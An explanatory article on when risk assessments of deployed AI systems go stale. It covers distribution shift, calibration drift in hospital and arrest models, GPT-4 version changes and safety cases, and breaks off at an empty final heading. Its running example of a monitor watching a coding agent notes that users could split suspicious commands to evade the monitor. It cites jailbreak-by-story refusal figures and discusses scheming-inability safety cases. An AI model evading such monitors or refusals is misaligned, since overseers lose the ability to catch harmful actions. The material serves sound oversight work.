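# Expiry and re-checking of time-limited risk assessments for deployed AI systems

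## What a time-limited risk assessment claims and why it goes stale

A risk assessment of an AI system is a judgement of what harm the system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the risk is small enough to accept. Developers, organisations that use their systems, and outside reviewers write such assessments. The evidence usually comes from testing one version in one setting over a few weeks or months. The system then stays in service for longer, often in settings the tests didn't cover. To allow for this, a time-limited risk assessment restricts its judgement to a stated period or stated conditions.

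Time limits on risk assessments predate their use for AI. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for information security by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has organisations decide how long each result will be useful and under what conditions it will become irrelevant. How long a result is useful depends on the decision it supports. An assessment that supports a slow-changing policy needs to stay relevant for a long time, while one that supports a temporary security control may be useful only until the next release of the product that provides the control.

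### The record and the claim

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and executes commands with little supervision. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the agent's actions and flags harmful ones, such as deleting a customer's data or copying a password to an outside server. In January the company's testers collect 2,000 harmful actions, run the monitor on them and find that it misses 20, or 1%. The company has already decided to accept a miss rate of up to 2%. In its January report, the company concludes that the monitor is safe enough to run until June.

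That report records that this version of the monitor missed 1% of the harmful actions in the January test. If the testers counted correctly, this will remain true whatever happens later. The report also claims that the monitor will stay within the 2% limit until June. This claim is about actions that nobody has tested yet, so it needs the further premise, easily left unwritten, that the harmful actions of the coming months will resemble the January ones in whatever respects matter to the monitor.

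The January test found 20 misses in 2,000 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate of about 0.6% to 1.5%. That was good enough evidence for January. Testing 20,000 cases would have narrowed the interval, but it would not have shown whether the rate holds in later months.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also describes the steps from record to claim. Evaluators hold the model, prompt and tools fixed, repeat the runs in a controlled environment, and pass the results to whoever decides whether to deploy the system or give it more autonomy. Holding these conditions fixed makes the runs comparable, but they may not stay fixed once the system is in service.

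The step can also fail before anything has changed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, externally reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low for "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and criticised the rigour of the argument and the interpretation of some results. Age is therefore only one thing to check about an assessment. Renewing the date does not help if the assessment never had enough support, because the problem was there from the start.

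### Expiry by date and expiry by event

The terms below recur throughout the subject. The right-hand column applies each of them to the monitor.

| Term | Meaning | In the monitor example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment window | The dates between which the assessors gathered their evidence | January |
| Validity period | The time for which the assessors claim that the assessment holds | From the January report until June |
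| Validity condition | A fact about the system or its surroundings that must stay true for the assessment to hold | The agent has the same tools as in January |
| Trigger | An event, fixed in advance, that calls for a re-check before the due date | Someone gives the agent a new tool |
| Re-check | New work to find out whether the assessment still holds, from one repeated test to a full reassessment | Testers run the monitor on fresh harmful actions |
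| Lapse | To stop counting as permission or reassurance automatically, without a finding that the risk has risen | June arrives, nobody has renewed the assessment, and the company may no longer rely on it |
| Stale | Without the support of its evidence any longer, whether or not anyone has noticed | The tools have changed and nobody has tested the monitor on the new ones |

The assessment window and the validity period are easy to confuse because a report often has a single date on its cover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) distinguishes them. It covers the risk that AI agents inside frontier AI companies start running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and its assessment window is 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its overall conclusion is about agents "at the time of our assessment". METR expected the picture to change substantially in the following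 months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but did not promise that the finding would hold until then.

An assessment can also go stale months before it lapses, or lapse while its conclusion is still true, because staleness depends on the evidence and lapse is set by a rule about what people may rely on.

An assessment may expire on a set date, after a specified event, or at whichever comes sooner. US federal computer security has long used both dates and events. In *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization*, Dempsey, Ross and Stine (2014) distinguished time-driven from event-driven reviews of the permission to operate an information system. In their example of a time-driven schedule, the responsible official reviews high-impact systems weekly, moderate-impact systems every two weeks and low-impact systems monthly. Event-driven reviews start as soon as a trigger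 occurs, such as new information about threats, a significant change to the system or its environment, or a change in the official who authorises the system. That official then reviews the security information. If the event has raised risk above what the organisation tolerates, a reauthorisation may follow, either complete or limited to what the event affected. According to the paper's web page, NIST has since incorporated this guidance into its main document on the subject.

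Expiry dates and triggers cover each other's weaknesses. An expiry date takes effect even if nobody notices a change, but it leaves the assessment in force until then, even if something changes the day after signature. A trigger can end the assessment on the day of the change, provided that someone foresaw that kind of change and someone reports it.

Choosing an expiry date needs particular care for AI, because developers change their systems on purpose. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the reviewers, the company also assumed that if a model stayed below an alert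 threshold, models developed before the next regular test would stay below the dangerous capability level too. The reviewers objected that some of the underlying abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, make a product more useful, so the developer would be working to increase them. They recommended that reviewers obtain a justification for the length of the validity period, and that the safety case include an argument about what observed behaviour would invalidate it. This seems right for any system still under development, because a date alone rests on a guess about the developer's plans, which an outside reader usually cannot check.

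### When the cases change

Much of the technical work on ageing assessments concerns changes in the cases a system meets. Let X be what the system receives and Y the label, meaning the correct answer. For the monitor, X is an agent's action and its context, and Y is "harmful" or "harmless". The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of case and correct answer. Distribution shift means that P(X,Y) in use differs from P(X,Y) in the assessment. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states the resulting problem in general form, as how to put an upper bound on a model's error on a target distribution, given its error on a different source distribution and some measure of the distance between the two.

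The joint distribution P(X, Y) factors as P(X)·P(Y|X) or as P(Y)·P(X|Y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts the common types of distribution shift by which factor changes.

Covariate shift changes P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given an input, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the drawing looks quite different from the photographs.

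In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the frequency of each label, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of features for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the usual example of a disease that becomes more or less common while infected people show the same features as before.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the correct answer for a given input. The same paper gives the example of two towns where the news articles may be identical, but what counts as local news in one is world news in the other.

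These names identify where a change starts, but other quantities change with it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists P(X) and P(Y|X) as also changing under label shift. During an epidemic, for example, more people have a cough, and any one person with a cough is more likely to have the disease. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* observes that whether to call a change covariate shift or label shift depends mostly on whether one assumes that the inputs cause the labels or the reverse.

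None of these shifts is necessarily harmful. Let e(x) be the probability that the system errs on case x. The system's overall error rate is the average of e(x), weighted by P(x). Covariate shift changes the weights but not e(x). If the coding agent moves from mostly Java to mostly Python and the monitor is equally good at both, the error rate stays the same even though the inputs look very different. If the new cases are easier for the monitor, the error rate falls.

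Label shift can increase the number of harmful actions the monitor misses without changing its miss rate. The miss rate counts harmful actions only, so it depends on what those actions look like, P(X|Y = harmful), which label shift doesn't change. Suppose the agent takes a million actions a month, of which 100 are harmful. At a 1% miss rate, the monitor lets through one of them. If 1,000 become harmful and they look the same as before, the miss rate is still 1%, but the monitor lets through ten. This increase doesn't affect whether a company meets a limit on the miss rate, but it may seriously breach a limit on missed actions per month. A harmful shift is one that raises the error or harm rate above an agreed limit, so whether a given shift is harmful depends partly on what people agreed to limit.

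Concept shift can be harmless too, for instance when the definition changes only for cases that never come up. At the other extreme, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* gives the example of a two-class task in which every label is reversed, so that a system that was always right becomes always wrong on the same inputs. Comparing only the inputs before and after the change would show no difference. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any learned model, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and the model can adapt to it only through a later round of learning, possibly from newly labelled examples.

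### Causes outside the input data

The expected harm per case is the average of ℓ(Y, h(X)) over the distribution P(X,Y), where X is the input, Y is the correct answer and h is the system. The loss ℓ is the damage that follows when the system answers h(X) and the correct answer is Y. Distribution shift refers only to changes in P. An assessment can also go stale because h or ℓ changes, or because P begins to depend on h.

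A deployed system changes when the supplier updates the model, an engineer edits its instructions, or an operator connects more software to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a deployment may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. It adds that a modest-looking improvement on a general benchmark may matter a great deal in a particular operational setting. A small change in a headline score is therefore weak grounds for applying an old assessment to a new version.

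People also adapt to a system once it is in use. A hospital that acts on a risk score treats high-scoring patients sooner, and fewer of them then deteriorate than the score predicted. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that introducing a predictor into a decision process can by itself cause concept shift, even without covariate shift, and that this can affect both accuracy and fairness. Similarly, programmers tired of the monitor's interruptions might learn to have the agent split one suspicious command into several that look harmless. Tests run before deployment don't contain such behaviour, because it is a response to deployment. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) lists human adaptation among the reasons evidence about AI may become obsolete in months or even weeks, whereas evidence in traditional domains would last for years. That argument is about AI in general, and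 how long any one assessment stays valid still depends on which of its own conditions change.

The remaining cause is that a single error can come to do more harm. Suppose the agent works on a practice database in January, and in April the company fills that database with live customer records. The agent issues the same commands and the monitor still misses 1% of the harmful ones, but each miss can now do far more harm. Measuring the miss rate would not reveal this change. The company would have to ask whether 2% was still a sensible limit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which covers workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, makes the general point that risk depends on both the model and its context, such as who has access to it and what platform it is part of.

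### The monitor in March

In March the company gives the coding agent a new tool for changing the company's cloud server settings. Nobody changes the monitor. A fifth of the agent's harmful actions now go through the new tool, and the monitor misses 16% of those while still missing 1% of the rest. The overall miss rate becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 16% = 4%, twice the accepted limit. Nobody in the company knows this figure. To estimate it, someone would have to find and label harmful actions from March.

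The January record is still accurate. The monitor missed 20 of those 2,000 actions, and that result gave the company good reason to start using it. In this example, the record even remains a fair guide to four fifths of the harmful actions in March, but the company could know that only by checking that the new tool had not changed the older kinds of action.

The January report no longer supports the claim that the miss rate is below 2%, nor does it support the opposite claim, since the testers never saw an action that used the new tool. If the monitor happened to handle the tool well, the true rate might have stayed at 1%, but the assessment would still be stale because it would be correct only by luck. A company that waits for proof of harm before it calls an assessment stale has misunderstood that the assessment was evidence only about the kinds of actions the testers saw.

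The monitor's version number is the same in March as in January, so a report whose only validity condition was "this version of the monitor" would still appear to be in force, even though the monitored agent has changed. With an expiry date in June and no trigger, the company would run at double its own limit for about three months before anyone had a reason to check. A trigger on new tools would have required a re-check in March, on the tool's first day.

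## How changes in use have made earlier assessments wrong

The miss rate of the monitor in the example rose from 1% to 4% because its surroundings changed. Researchers have measured similar changes in real systems in hospitals, criminal justice and chatbots. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, because their staff eventually record whether patients whom a model rated high-risk fell ill or died. Some of the systems below had problems within a month, others drifted over ten years, and a few kept working even though their data had clearly changed.

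### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

Many US hospitals use a model from the health-records supplier Epic Systems that scores inpatients for risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and alerts staff when a score is high enough. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned the model off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blamed spurious alerts and wrote that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, and with them the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. If so, this was concept shift, because the same fever now indicated a different risk of sepsis. One co-author chairs the committee that made the decision, so the account is first-hand, but it is a short letter to a journal and contains no measurements.

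*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted sepsis alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. In the week of a hospital's first COVID-19 case, 9% of inpatients triggered an alert each day, about the same as in the two months before. The share rose to 11%, 15%, 21% and 23% over the next four weeks. Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of inpatients fell by 35% while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, when nurses reported that there were too many.

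Covariate shift explains part of this. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and a larger share of them triggered alerts. The total number of alerts also rose. Cancellations can't explain that, because keeping healthier patients away doesn't raise anyone else's score, so the hospitals must also have had more patients with high scores. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures show a heavier burden on staff but not how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

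The model also performed poorly before the pandemic. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent validation in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) and about seven in eight of its alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%). The data came from nearly 30,000 Michigan patients in 2018 and 2019, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. Assessors who re-checked the model in April 2020 and found it missing two thirds of cases might have blamed the pandemic for a fault that was already there. Measuring decay requires an earlier measurement from the same place.

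### Predicted risks that drift too high

The kidney and heart models below became less well calibrated, which the most common accuracy measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or c-statistic), does not detect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual frequencies, so about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome. AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Doubling every predicted risk would make a well-calibrated model overestimate risk without changing its AUROC.

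Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, fitted seven kinds of model to predict which patients would develop kidney injury in hospital. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested the models on admissions up to 2012. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 while all the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, patients got older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. These changes combine label shift with covariate shift. The lower incidence alone would make a model whose predictions still averaged 7.7% overestimate the risk by about a quarter. Someone who checked only the AUROC could have renewed the assessment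 every year for nine years without noticing the growing overestimation.

The same review reports a larger drift in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. The data cover 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. At the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. A fixed formula can give a higher average only if its inputs change, so surgeons were operating on patients with more risk factors (covariate shift). A smaller share of those patients died, so the risk of death for a given set of risk factors must have fallen (concept shift).

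In criminal justice, overestimating a person's risk can lead a judge to refuse bail or impose a longer sentence. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, studied 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago, using arrest records from 1995 to 2020. They fitted models to people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied those models to people born in the mid-1990s. A logistic regression with six established risk factors, such as sex, family poverty and self-control, overpredicted arrest in the younger group by 89%. A model with 35 factors overpredicted it by 56%.

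These percentages come from regressing actual arrests on predicted probabilities, where a slope of 1 means good calibration. For the six-factor model, the slope was 0.97 in the older group and 0.53 in the younger, so its predictions for the younger group were about 1.89 times the actual arrest rates (1/0.53). Where the model predicted a 40% chance of arrest, only about 21% of the younger people were arrested. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.726 in the older group to 0.669 in the younger.

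Arrests in Chicago had dropped steeply over the period, but lowering every prediction by the same amount would not be enough to fix the model, because the relationship between some risk factors and arrest had also changed, which is known as concept shift. Having a single caregiver added 0.16 to the log-odds of arrest in the older group and 0.68 in the younger. The coefficient for having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant went from −0.50 to +0.45, while those for sex and low self-control hardly changed. Adding a person's arrests at 17 and 18 as a predictor of later arrest reduced the error but left a slope of 0.60.

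Montana and colleagues also report that models fitted to the older and younger groups agreed on only 53%, on average, of the people in the highest-risk quarter. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for overprediction because some of the disagreement is probably noise, as the coefficients for the younger group have larger standard errors. They compare the 53% with overlaps of 65% to 98% between different methods on the older group, but they fitted those methods to the same people, so the comparison doesn't account for this noise.

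The researchers tested their own models on a general population, so a court's tool applied to defendants might drift by more or less. Courts keep such tools for a long time. Montana and colleagues mention that New York City used one from 2003 to 2020 without an update.

### Shifts that hurt and shifts that did not

In each of these cases, researchers looked where something had gone wrong or was likely to. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) instead tested a range of possible changes on one model, a neural network that predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. They tested for shifts between groups of patients, hospitals and periods with a statistical method that needs no labels, then checked whether the predictions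 had got worse.

Some of the largest drops in AUROC followed changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests: BNP, which indicates strain on the heart, and D-dimer, which indicates clotting. After the BNP change, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the D-dimer change, it fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for cancers. The recorded inputs had changed, which is covariate shift, and their meaning may have changed too. If doctors order a test only when they suspect a problem, the order itself is evidence of that problem, and it becomes weaker evidence once they order the test for other reasons.

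The Toronto researchers detected no shift from a change that sounds at least as serious. In February 2015 two of the hospitals replaced their troponin test, which shows damage to the heart muscle, with a more sensitive version, an upgrade that Finlayson and colleagues list as a typical cause of shift. The researchers also found no shift between male and female patients. Models that they trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. For the COVID-19 pandemic, they found a shift only in April 2020, during the first wave, and not in the period as a whole. A comparison of yearly averages could easily have missed it.

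Even a shift that alters a model's predictions may make no practical difference. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at several hospitals. Their AUROC did not change significantly over the years. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but without affecting the models' clinical usefulness as measured by decision curve analysis, which weighs the patients a model rightly flags against those it flags needlessly. This makes sense when clinicians act at a threshold. A hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% will treat a patient whether the prediction is 30% or 35%.

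Drift changes decisions closer to the threshold. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examines a model for predicting sepsis in intensive care, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. About 11 of every 100 patients develop sepsis. At a 10% threshold, the model would miss one more of those 11 than it did on the earlier patients, and needlessly flag seven more of the other 89. This is a fairly modest decline for a decade-old model.

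### When the supplier changes the model

The hospital and arrest models stayed the same while the cases changed, but the supplier of an online language model can replace the model while users keep asking the same questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on identical prompts. Those versions are now outdated, but the study's design is still useful because it isolates the effect of changing the model.

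| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly calls a number prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Writes code that passes its tests exactly as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Same code, after removal of any surrounding text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Directly answers a sensitive question that it should refuse (100 questions) | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
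| Same questions, inside a story designed to get round refusals | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 wrote better code in June than in March, but it put formatting marks around the code that stopped it from running unless they were removed. The effect of the change therefore depended on how the code was used. The success rate would have fallen sharply for a company whose software ran the output directly, but risen for a programmer who copied the code out of a chat window.

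GPT-4 became more cautious on sensitive questions over the three months, while GPT-3.5 answered slightly more of them when users asked directly. Someone who had assessed either model in March could not have guessed which way its behavior had changed just from knowing it had been updated.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) made a well-known objection to the result for prime numbers. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, only that it responded differently to certain prompts. They distinguish capability from behaviour, because a model may not display a capability in response to a given prompt. A model acquires its capabilities during months of expensive pre-training, which developers don't repeat for an update. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, strongly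 affects behaviour.

Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised the test. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that all 500 numbers in the original version were primes. They say the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so a change of guess looked like a collapse in ability. The decline disappeared when they tested composite numbers.

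The figures in the table come from a later version of the paper, with 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's score still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, so the all-prime test cannot fully explain the decline. But the paper's analysis supports the broader objection. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, which raised GPT-4's score from 59.6% to 84.0% in March. In June the model did not follow it, gave answers averaging four characters, and scored 51% with or without it. Without the instruction, the two versions were less than nine points apart, so most of the decline came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to that instruction.

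A change in a deployed model's behaviour is enough to make an assessment of the service out of date, because users are affected by how the model responds to the prompts they actually send. The difference between changed behaviour and lost capability matters more when choosing a remedy, since a slightly different prompt may restore the old performance. It also matters when assessors conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because failure on one set of prompts is weak evidence that an ability is absent if rewording them can bring it back.

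Other measurements from the same year found smaller changes. *ChatLog* (2023) repeatedly tested ChatGPT on questions from 21 language benchmarks, some daily and some monthly. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found were below 5%. But a small change in average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed, as the update corrected some errors and introduced others. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that July that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most metrics had improved.

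A language model's performance can also vary when nobody updates it. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* describes a more recent experiment, which trained small language models to identify neck fractures in radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022, in 90-day windows. The patients' ages, the frequency of fractures and the vocabulary of the reports had changed. The experiment measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed fractures and false findings. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with about four billion parameters averaged 0.871, with a standard deviation of 0.062 between windows. The version with one billion averaged 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.100.

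These figures vary between windows but do not establish a steady decline. The variation matters for re-checks because a test run in a good quarter can miss poor performance in another. A different training method raised the smaller model's average to 0.750 and made its performance steadier. The experiment used archived reports, so it is only indirect evidence about deployed chatbots or the classifiers that screen them for harmful content.

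### What the 91% figure measures

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues looked for a general pattern in how models age. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets and reported degradation over time in 91% of the 128 combinations. The study does not show that 91% of AI systems in general degrade.

The researchers simulated deployments by choosing a random date, training a model on the preceding year of data and testing it on data from some random number of days later. Their measure was the relative error

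E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ is the date of training and dT is the model's age in days. A value of 1 means that the model is as accurate as when it was new. Because MSE squares the errors, a value of 2 corresponds to typical errors about 41% larger.

The paper doesn't state how far this ratio had to rise, or for how long, before a combination counted towards the 91%. In a separate analysis, the researchers treat a model as accurate while the ratio stays below 2, but they show results for only two datasets. The 91% figure therefore doesn't show how bad the degradation was, how soon it came, or how often it would have exceeded a set limit.

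The 128 combinations are also not independent. Fifteen of the datasets record flight delays at US airports, eleven record share prices, and the rest cover four outpatient facilities and the weather in Basel. All the tasks are numerical forecasts, and it is unknown how far the results apply to a language model or a content classifier.

Vela and colleagues go further and conclude that ageing is separate from changes in the data and that its true causes lie in the models, which seems wrong as stated. A fixed model has the same expected error on any two samples from the same distribution, so if its error rises systematically, the joint distribution of the inputs and the quantity to be predicted, P(X,Y), has changed. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes in that quantity, but this doesn't rule out gradual or seasonal changes, or changes in how the inputs relate to it. Their experiments do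 show that a change in the data can make one model much less accurate without affecting another.

### Better predictors than age

On one dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a ridge regression, a simple linear model, of the same age and trained on the same data, stayed accurate throughout. In other combinations of model and dataset, the error rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, so a model could do better a year after training than six months after it. A rule based on age alone would give the wrong result in both cases.

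The type of model does not reliably predict whether its calibration will last. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, trained seven types on patients from 2006 and tested them on the next seven years. The neural network stayed calibrated and the others drifted. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which plain logistic regression stayed calibrated over time, while the calibration of random forests and boosted trees got worse. Finding out how a particular model changes over time requires testing that model on successive periods of its own data.

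Changes in the conditions a model depends on are more informative, though the relevant condition differs between systems. In the mortality study, Davis and colleagues linked drift to changes in the mix of patients, not in the death rate or the effects of individual risk factors. For the Chicago arrest models, changes in those effects were a large part of the problem. The kidney-injury study recommends that hospitals respond to periods of rapid drift rather than only updating models once or twice a year.

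In a simulation running from March 2019 to August 2020, Subasri and colleagues found that updating the mortality model when they detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it alone. They tuned the settings on this same data, which probably makes the result look better than it is. The finding that these updates helped is more credible than the reported size of the gain, an AUROC 0.44 higher than with an unchanged model. A gain that large is hard to believe when chance is 0.5 and the model's reported scores for groups of diagnoses were between 0.75 and 0.87.

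Many of the changes that make an assessment wrong are visible on the day they happen. Finlayson and colleagues' examples include a new type of scanner, a switch to new diagnosis codes, a merger that brings in rural patients, and a payment rule that leads hospitals to record more sepsis. In each case someone in the organisation knows about the change, although often not the person responsible for the model. A supplier's update to a model is also visible if the supplier announces it.

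A re-checking schedule based on a measured rate of decay also needs to account for how far the original result was below the limit. If the limit is missing 2% of harmful actions, a monitor that missed 1% when assessed can double its miss rate without exceeding the limit, while one that missed 1.8% has room for an increase of only 0.2 percentage points.

An assessment's age is still useful when changes happen without announcement. For example, the link between single-parent households and arrest changed gradually, and no single event alerted the users of an arrest model. In such cases, elapsed time is a rough proxy for how much may have changed, but the studies here give no common rate for estimating change from time.

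## Recording what an assessment depends on

People who change a hospital's blood test or give an AI agent a new tool often don't know which risk assessments relied on the old setup. They can find out from a written list of validity conditions, provided that each condition comes with a sign that someone can look for.

### The conditions and their signs

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) say that developers should record the scope of an assessment by describing the system and its intended use in detail. Developers should also state which later changes the assessment already allows for and which require an update. They should list any other restrictions, such as an expiry date, an assumption that a safeguard resists attack, or a use they did not consider.

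Assessors can easily leave out the list of changes that an assessment allows. Without that list, someone who later learns that the operator has reworded one of the model's instructions can't tell whether the assessors would have thought the change mattered. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the system exceeds the buffer, the developer must prepare a new assessment.

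| Condition | What to record | Sign that it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier of every model involved | The supplier's software returns a different identifier, or saved test cases get different answers |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | The full text | A comparison with the saved text finds a difference |
| Tools and permissions | Every tool, account and database the system can reach | A new entry in the settings or access logs |
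| Safeguards | Each filter, monitor and human review step, with its settings | Someone has changed a setting, or the share of blocked requests moves sharply |
| User population | Who may use the system, and for what | The operator opens it to a new group, country or language |
| Volume of use | Requests or actions per month | The monthly count passes the assumed maximum |
| Attackers' known methods | The techniques that testers tried, with dates | Someone reports a technique that is not on the list |
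| Quality of the test | How testers chose the cases and how hard they tried to make the system fail | Better prompts raise the score, or a harmful case turns up that resembles nothing in the test |

The exact identifier matters because a product name can cover several models. The March and June 2023 versions that Chen and colleagues compared were both called GPT-4.

Higher usage can undermine a safeguard even if nobody changes the system. Suppose the coding agent's monitor flags one action in a thousand, and staff read every flagged action. If the agent goes from one million actions a month to five million, staff will have 5,000 to read each month instead of 1,000, and may start approving them unread.

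The quality of the test is the hardest condition to write down, because it consists largely of assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and have outside experts review them. A test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability rests on at least three:

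- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test's substitute tasks would also fail the dangerous task itself.
- The evaluators have got the best performance out of the model that it can give.

Predicting the abilities of future models requires further assumptions, for example that tests happen often enough to catch warning signs before a dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially for harm caused by AI systems acting on their own. They want regulators to halt development where the justification is inadequate.

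The list is useful even to someone who rejects that last step, because an assumption has to be stated before anyone can monitor whether it still holds. If the assessors admit that they cannot justify an assumption, readers also know not to apply the result beyond the specific tests. Barnett and Thiergart accept that publication could alert attackers to new methods, so some entries may have to stay confidential.

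Listing what an assessment depends on can also become a formality. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that a completed documentation checklist is not enough. It has providers supply evidence of a system's capabilities and known limitations, and deployers justify applying that evidence to their own setting. This division is sensible because a provider can confirm a model's version but usually doesn't know which databases a deployer has connected to it.

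### Claim, argument and evidence

Unlike a list of conditions, a safety case shows what follows when a condition fails, because it links each piece of evidence to the claims that rest on it. The claim states what is supposed to be true, the evidence consists of test results and other observations, and the argument explains why the evidence is good enough to support the claim.

For the monitor, the main claim could be that until June at most 2% of the agent's harmful actions will take effect. It rests on three smaller claims:

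- In January, the monitor missed 1% of harmful actions. The evidence is the record of the 2,000 test cases.
- The harmful actions of the coming months will resemble the January ones. The evidence is that the agent's tools, instructions and users are the same.
- The company's software stops every action that the monitor flags. The evidence is a separate test of that software.

The argument is that if the monitor flags at least 98% of harmful actions and the software stops everything flagged, at most 2% get through.

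Leaving out the argument makes a safety case harder to maintain. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument linking the two. If the evidence later changes, a reader has no stated reasoning to check. Including a full argument doesn't guarantee that it is sound, and *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* acknowledges the objection that large, complex arguments can appear plausible and still contain flaws.

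### Indicators attached to claims

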